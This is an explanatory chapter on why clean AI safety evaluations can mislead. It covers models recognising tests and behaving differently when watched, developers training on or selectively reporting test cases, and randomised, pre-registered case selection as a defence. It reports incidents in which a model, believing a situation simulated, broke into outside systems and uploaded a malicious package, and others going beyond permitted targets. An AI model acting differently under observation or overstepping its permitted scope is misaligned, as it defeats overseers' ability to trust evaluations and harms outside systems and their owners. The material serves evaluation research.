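An evaluator who generalizes from tested to untested cases assumes that choosing a case does not change f(x), the chance that the model fails on it. But a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use. A developer who knows which cases an evaluator will use can also train the model on them, which makes failures rarer on those cases but perhaps not on others.

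### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. For agents using tools, the best score was 0.95.

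Li and colleagues ran a similar test on 12 models with 746 newer transcripts. They asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation arose from a real need, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that suggested a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did better than the company's other models.

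These scores depend partly on which model wrote the real transcripts. This explained 11% of the variation in how the models rated real transcripts. They tended to find conversations written by Claude more lifelike than those by GPT or Gemini models. The effect remained when Li and colleagues had another model rewrite up to nine of the last messages, so replaying production traffic may not remove it.

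The scores also measure only what a model can do when asked. To find out whether models think of tests unprompted, researchers count how often the models mention the possibility. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. When it reasoned before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 36.3% of cases that it might be in a test, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

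These counts miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't say so. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 often recognised evaluations but did not always mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports that researchers found signs of suspicion in the internal activity of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

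### Contrived cases are easier to recognise

A model may recognise a test because the surroundings look fake or because the task itself is suspicious. Souly and colleagues separated these causes using records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, a coding agent. They repeated the tasks in a simulated environment and asked models which of two transcripts was simulated. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. They then used the same environment for scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Every model they compared distinguished these from real work more easily, often citing the high stakes.

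OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar pattern. OpenAI compared simulated versions of its staff's coding tasks with a "honeypot" test, which combines very hard hacking problems with a forbidden shortcut. Astra reasoned about grading or monitoring significantly more often in the honeypot test, mostly by considering whether the task was deliberately impossible.

Searching for the worst behaviour can favour cases that look like tests. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, studied Petri, the automated auditing tool. They showed each tested model a transcript of an audit and one of a real conversation, and asked which was more realistic. If models could not tell them apart, they would have chosen the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 chose it 1%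 of the time. When the auditor revised each of its messages for realism, the figures rose to 26% and 6%.

The researchers also used a similar amount of computation to let the auditor try many approaches, and kept the conversation with the worst behaviour. The conversations kept this way contained more misbehaviour than the revised audits but were far less realistic. They were also three to five times as long as ordinary audits, which may explain part of the difference.

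In the more realistic audits, Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, while GPT-5.5 less often took drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. An evaluator who looks only at the most dramatic failures could therefore miss those that ordinary-looking requests bring out.

Random draws from real use look less suspicious to a model, but they rarely give it the chance to do something catastrophic. For this reason, Souly and colleagues think some recognition of tests may be unavoidable. They add that if a dangerous task also occurs in deployment, it will probably look suspicious to the model there too, so the test still represents that situation. This argument holds only if the real task would look about as suspicious as the test.

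### What recognition does to a clean result

Suppose an unsafe model passes every test in a campaign if it recognises the campaign, which happens with probability r. If it does not, the campaign exposes it with probability q₁. If safe models never fail, a clean result has the likelihood ratio

r + (1 − r)(1 − q₁)

| Chance that an unsafe model recognises the campaign | Likelihood ratio of a clean result, if q₁ is 90% | Probability that the model is unsafe, starting from even odds |
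|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 9% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 35% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 48% |

More tests of the same kind can raise q₁ towards 100%, but the likelihood ratio cannot fall below r, the chance that an unsafe model recognises the whole campaign. If r is 50%, even a million clean tests can at most halve the odds that the model is unsafe.

Test recognition does less damage if it varies independently from case to case. If a model recognises 90% of 3,000 test cases, about 300 still show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate under that condition then rises from 0.1% to 1%. The evaluator cannot find those 300 by removing every transcript that mentions a test, because the model sometimes recognises a test without saying so.

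Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often mentioned being tested. *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, from gentic.news, quotes Apollo's conclusion that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

A model's recognition that it is being tested weakens a clean result only if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. Mentions of testing fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%, according to Longterm Wiki. This suggests that recognition had been preventing some misbehaviour, although suppressing the features could also have disrupted the model in other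 ways.

OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is more reassuring. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%, and Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. When OpenAI kept only the tasks on which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer. The improvement is therefore not explained by tasks on which a model said it suspected a test, but Astra could still have behaved better because it recognised tests without saying so.

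### When a model mistakes reality for a test

A model can also behave worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation.

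Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions came with reasoning that clearly identified the system as real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but the preceding context had biased its conclusions.

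The researchers then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. When they added stronger signs of reality, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload plan, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

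Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake.

These failures fit two hypotheses. The model may cause harm only when it correctly concludes that a situation is simulated, or whenever it can convince itself of this, rightly or wrongly. If both hypotheses predict the same behaviour in simulations, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and more simulated runs will not distinguish them. For Mythos 5, the real incident is strong evidence for the second hypothesis, because the model wrongly concluded that the situation was simulated. The question is still open for the newer models.

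Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, so better realism by itself would not have revealed the problem before release. The tests were missing a whole class of cases, which is the central weakness of coverage.

### Training on known cases

If a developer trains a model on the exact cases in a test, an unsafe model can pass as reliably as a safe one, in which case a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1. This can happen unintentionally. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Ecosystem*, a draft textbook chapter, describes how published test questions leak into training data, so that the test measures recall. A developer can also overfit to a hidden test by submitting many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best.

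Suppose 100 versions of a model all have a true failure rate of 10%, and their results on a hidden set of 500 cases vary independently. The best-scoring version will typically show a failure rate of about 6.6%, although it is no safer than the rest. One defence, the Ladder mechanism, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin.

Evaluators can look for this kind of overfitting by comparing a model's results on published prompts with its results on new ones. The new prompts need to come from the same procedure as the published ones, because otherwise they might be harder. Suppose a model passes all 500 published prompts but fails 5 of 500 new ones. If the two sets were equally hard for the model, the chance that all five failures would be among the new prompts is about 3%.

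OpenAI included this kind of check in its jailbreak tests for Astra. Automated attackers wrote the prompts, and half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

A test built around a known incident is harder to interpret. After earlier OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that a model could pass many of the published safety tests without being better aligned.

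A new test by UK AISI supports some of that caution. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The test differs too much from the developer's own to compare the 12% directly with the developer's 0%, but it shows an outside evaluator finding a related fault that the developer's test had not revealed. UK AISI warns that Astra may have attacked only because it correctly suspected it was in a simulation.

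### Reporting the favourable results

A developer can also make a model look safer by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts and the developer runs ten independent test sets of 300 prompts each. Each set has a 4.9% chance of producing no failures, but there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten produces none. If safe models never fail, the likelihood ratio of a result with no failures, comparing this model with a safe one, is 0.049 when the set was chosen in advance and 0.40 when the developer publishes only the best of the ten.

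*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's summary, the paper found that some companies could test models privately and withdraw unfavourable results.

Leaving out results can be reasonable. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios, involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative. Anthropic disclosed the omission and its reason, so readers were not misled. But a developer that decides what to exclude after seeing the results could use the same reason to hide bad ones.

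### Why unpredictable selection helps

Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, which they first developed for arms control. An inspector can check only a few sites, and the other side decides where to break the rules. If the inspector always checks the same sites, the other side can follow the rules there and cheat elsewhere.

Suppose an evaluator can test 10 of 100 categories of harmful request, and the developer has repaired 80 of them. If the evaluator publishes the 10 in advance, the developer can make sure they are among the 80, and the tests will find nothing. If the evaluator instead draws 10 at random after the developer has finished, the chance of hitting at least one unrepaired category is

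1 − C(80, 10)/C(100, 10) ≈ 0.90

This assumes that testing an unrepaired category always reveals the fault. If testing reveals the fault only half the time, the chance of finding at least one fault is about 66%.

Random selection also gives the developer a reason to make more repairs. Suppose each of 100 categories needs a repair that costs 1 unit, and ten categories are tested at random. Each category has a 10% chance of selection, so a penalty of more than 10 units for each fault found makes it cheaper to repair every category. A single fixed penalty would have to exceed 100 units, because a developer who skips all the repairs saves 100 units and pays the penalty only once.

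The selection probabilities need not be equal. Suppose a fault in any of ten categories would be five times as harmful as a fault in any of the other 90. To minimise the worst expected harm from a single hidden fault after testing, the evaluator should test each dangerous category with a probability of about 80% and each of the others with a probability of about 2%. The developer still cannot safely neglect any category, and the evaluator can still use importance weighting because the probabilities are known.

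Random selection does not help if the model recognises every case or if the faulty category is missing from the list. The evaluator also needs fresh prompts within each category.

### Secret cases and public rules

Evaluators keep the prompts in a held-out test set secret so that developers cannot train on them. This is difficult when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the evaluator has to send the prompts there. The evaluator should treat each prompt as known to the developer after its first use, unless a contract or technical barrier prevents the developer from reading it.

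Outside evaluators can reduce the conflict of interest in a company testing its own product, but they often lack time and access. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could see the model's reasoning for only two of them. Outside evaluators can also have their own conflicts. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that an evaluator may depend on money from the companies it ranks or may favour a model it has invested in.

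Preparing for outside scrutiny can help a developer find cases it missed. Anthropic's first search, covering about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four cybersecurity incidents. The company found the fourth in a batch of transcripts it had missed, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it, so METR can look for cases that Anthropic did not select.

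Evaluators can keep the cases secret while registering the selection rule in advance. They would publish the categories, the selection probabilities, the number of tests, the scoring rule and the grounds for excluding a result, and commit to reporting every result not excluded on those grounds. After the developer has fixed the final version of the model, they would draw the cases using a random number that neither side controls, such as a public lottery result. This would prevent the developer from preparing for particular cases and the evaluator from picking cases to favour or harm the model.

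The main objection to secrecy, and a serious one, is that outsiders can't check whether the cases are any good. Chouldechova and colleagues could expose invalid test prompts because those prompts were public. A private test set with the same flaw could influence release decisions for years.

One reply is to publish part of the test set. Stanford AIMS Lab describes pairing a public version, which anyone can audit, with a private version that developers cannot train on. The public part is good evidence about the private part if the evaluator splits the cases at random. For example, if outsiders find no invalid prompts in a random sample of 100 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the share of invalid prompts in the full set is about 3%.

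Evaluators can also publish the private cases after retiring them. To prove that they have not changed the cases, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the full set before testing, which anyone can compare with a hash of the set published later. But the decision to release the model may come long before outsiders can check the cases, and writing replacements costs money. It may never be acceptable to publish prompts that contain dangerous information, such as details of a poison, and a second evaluator would have to check those in confidence.
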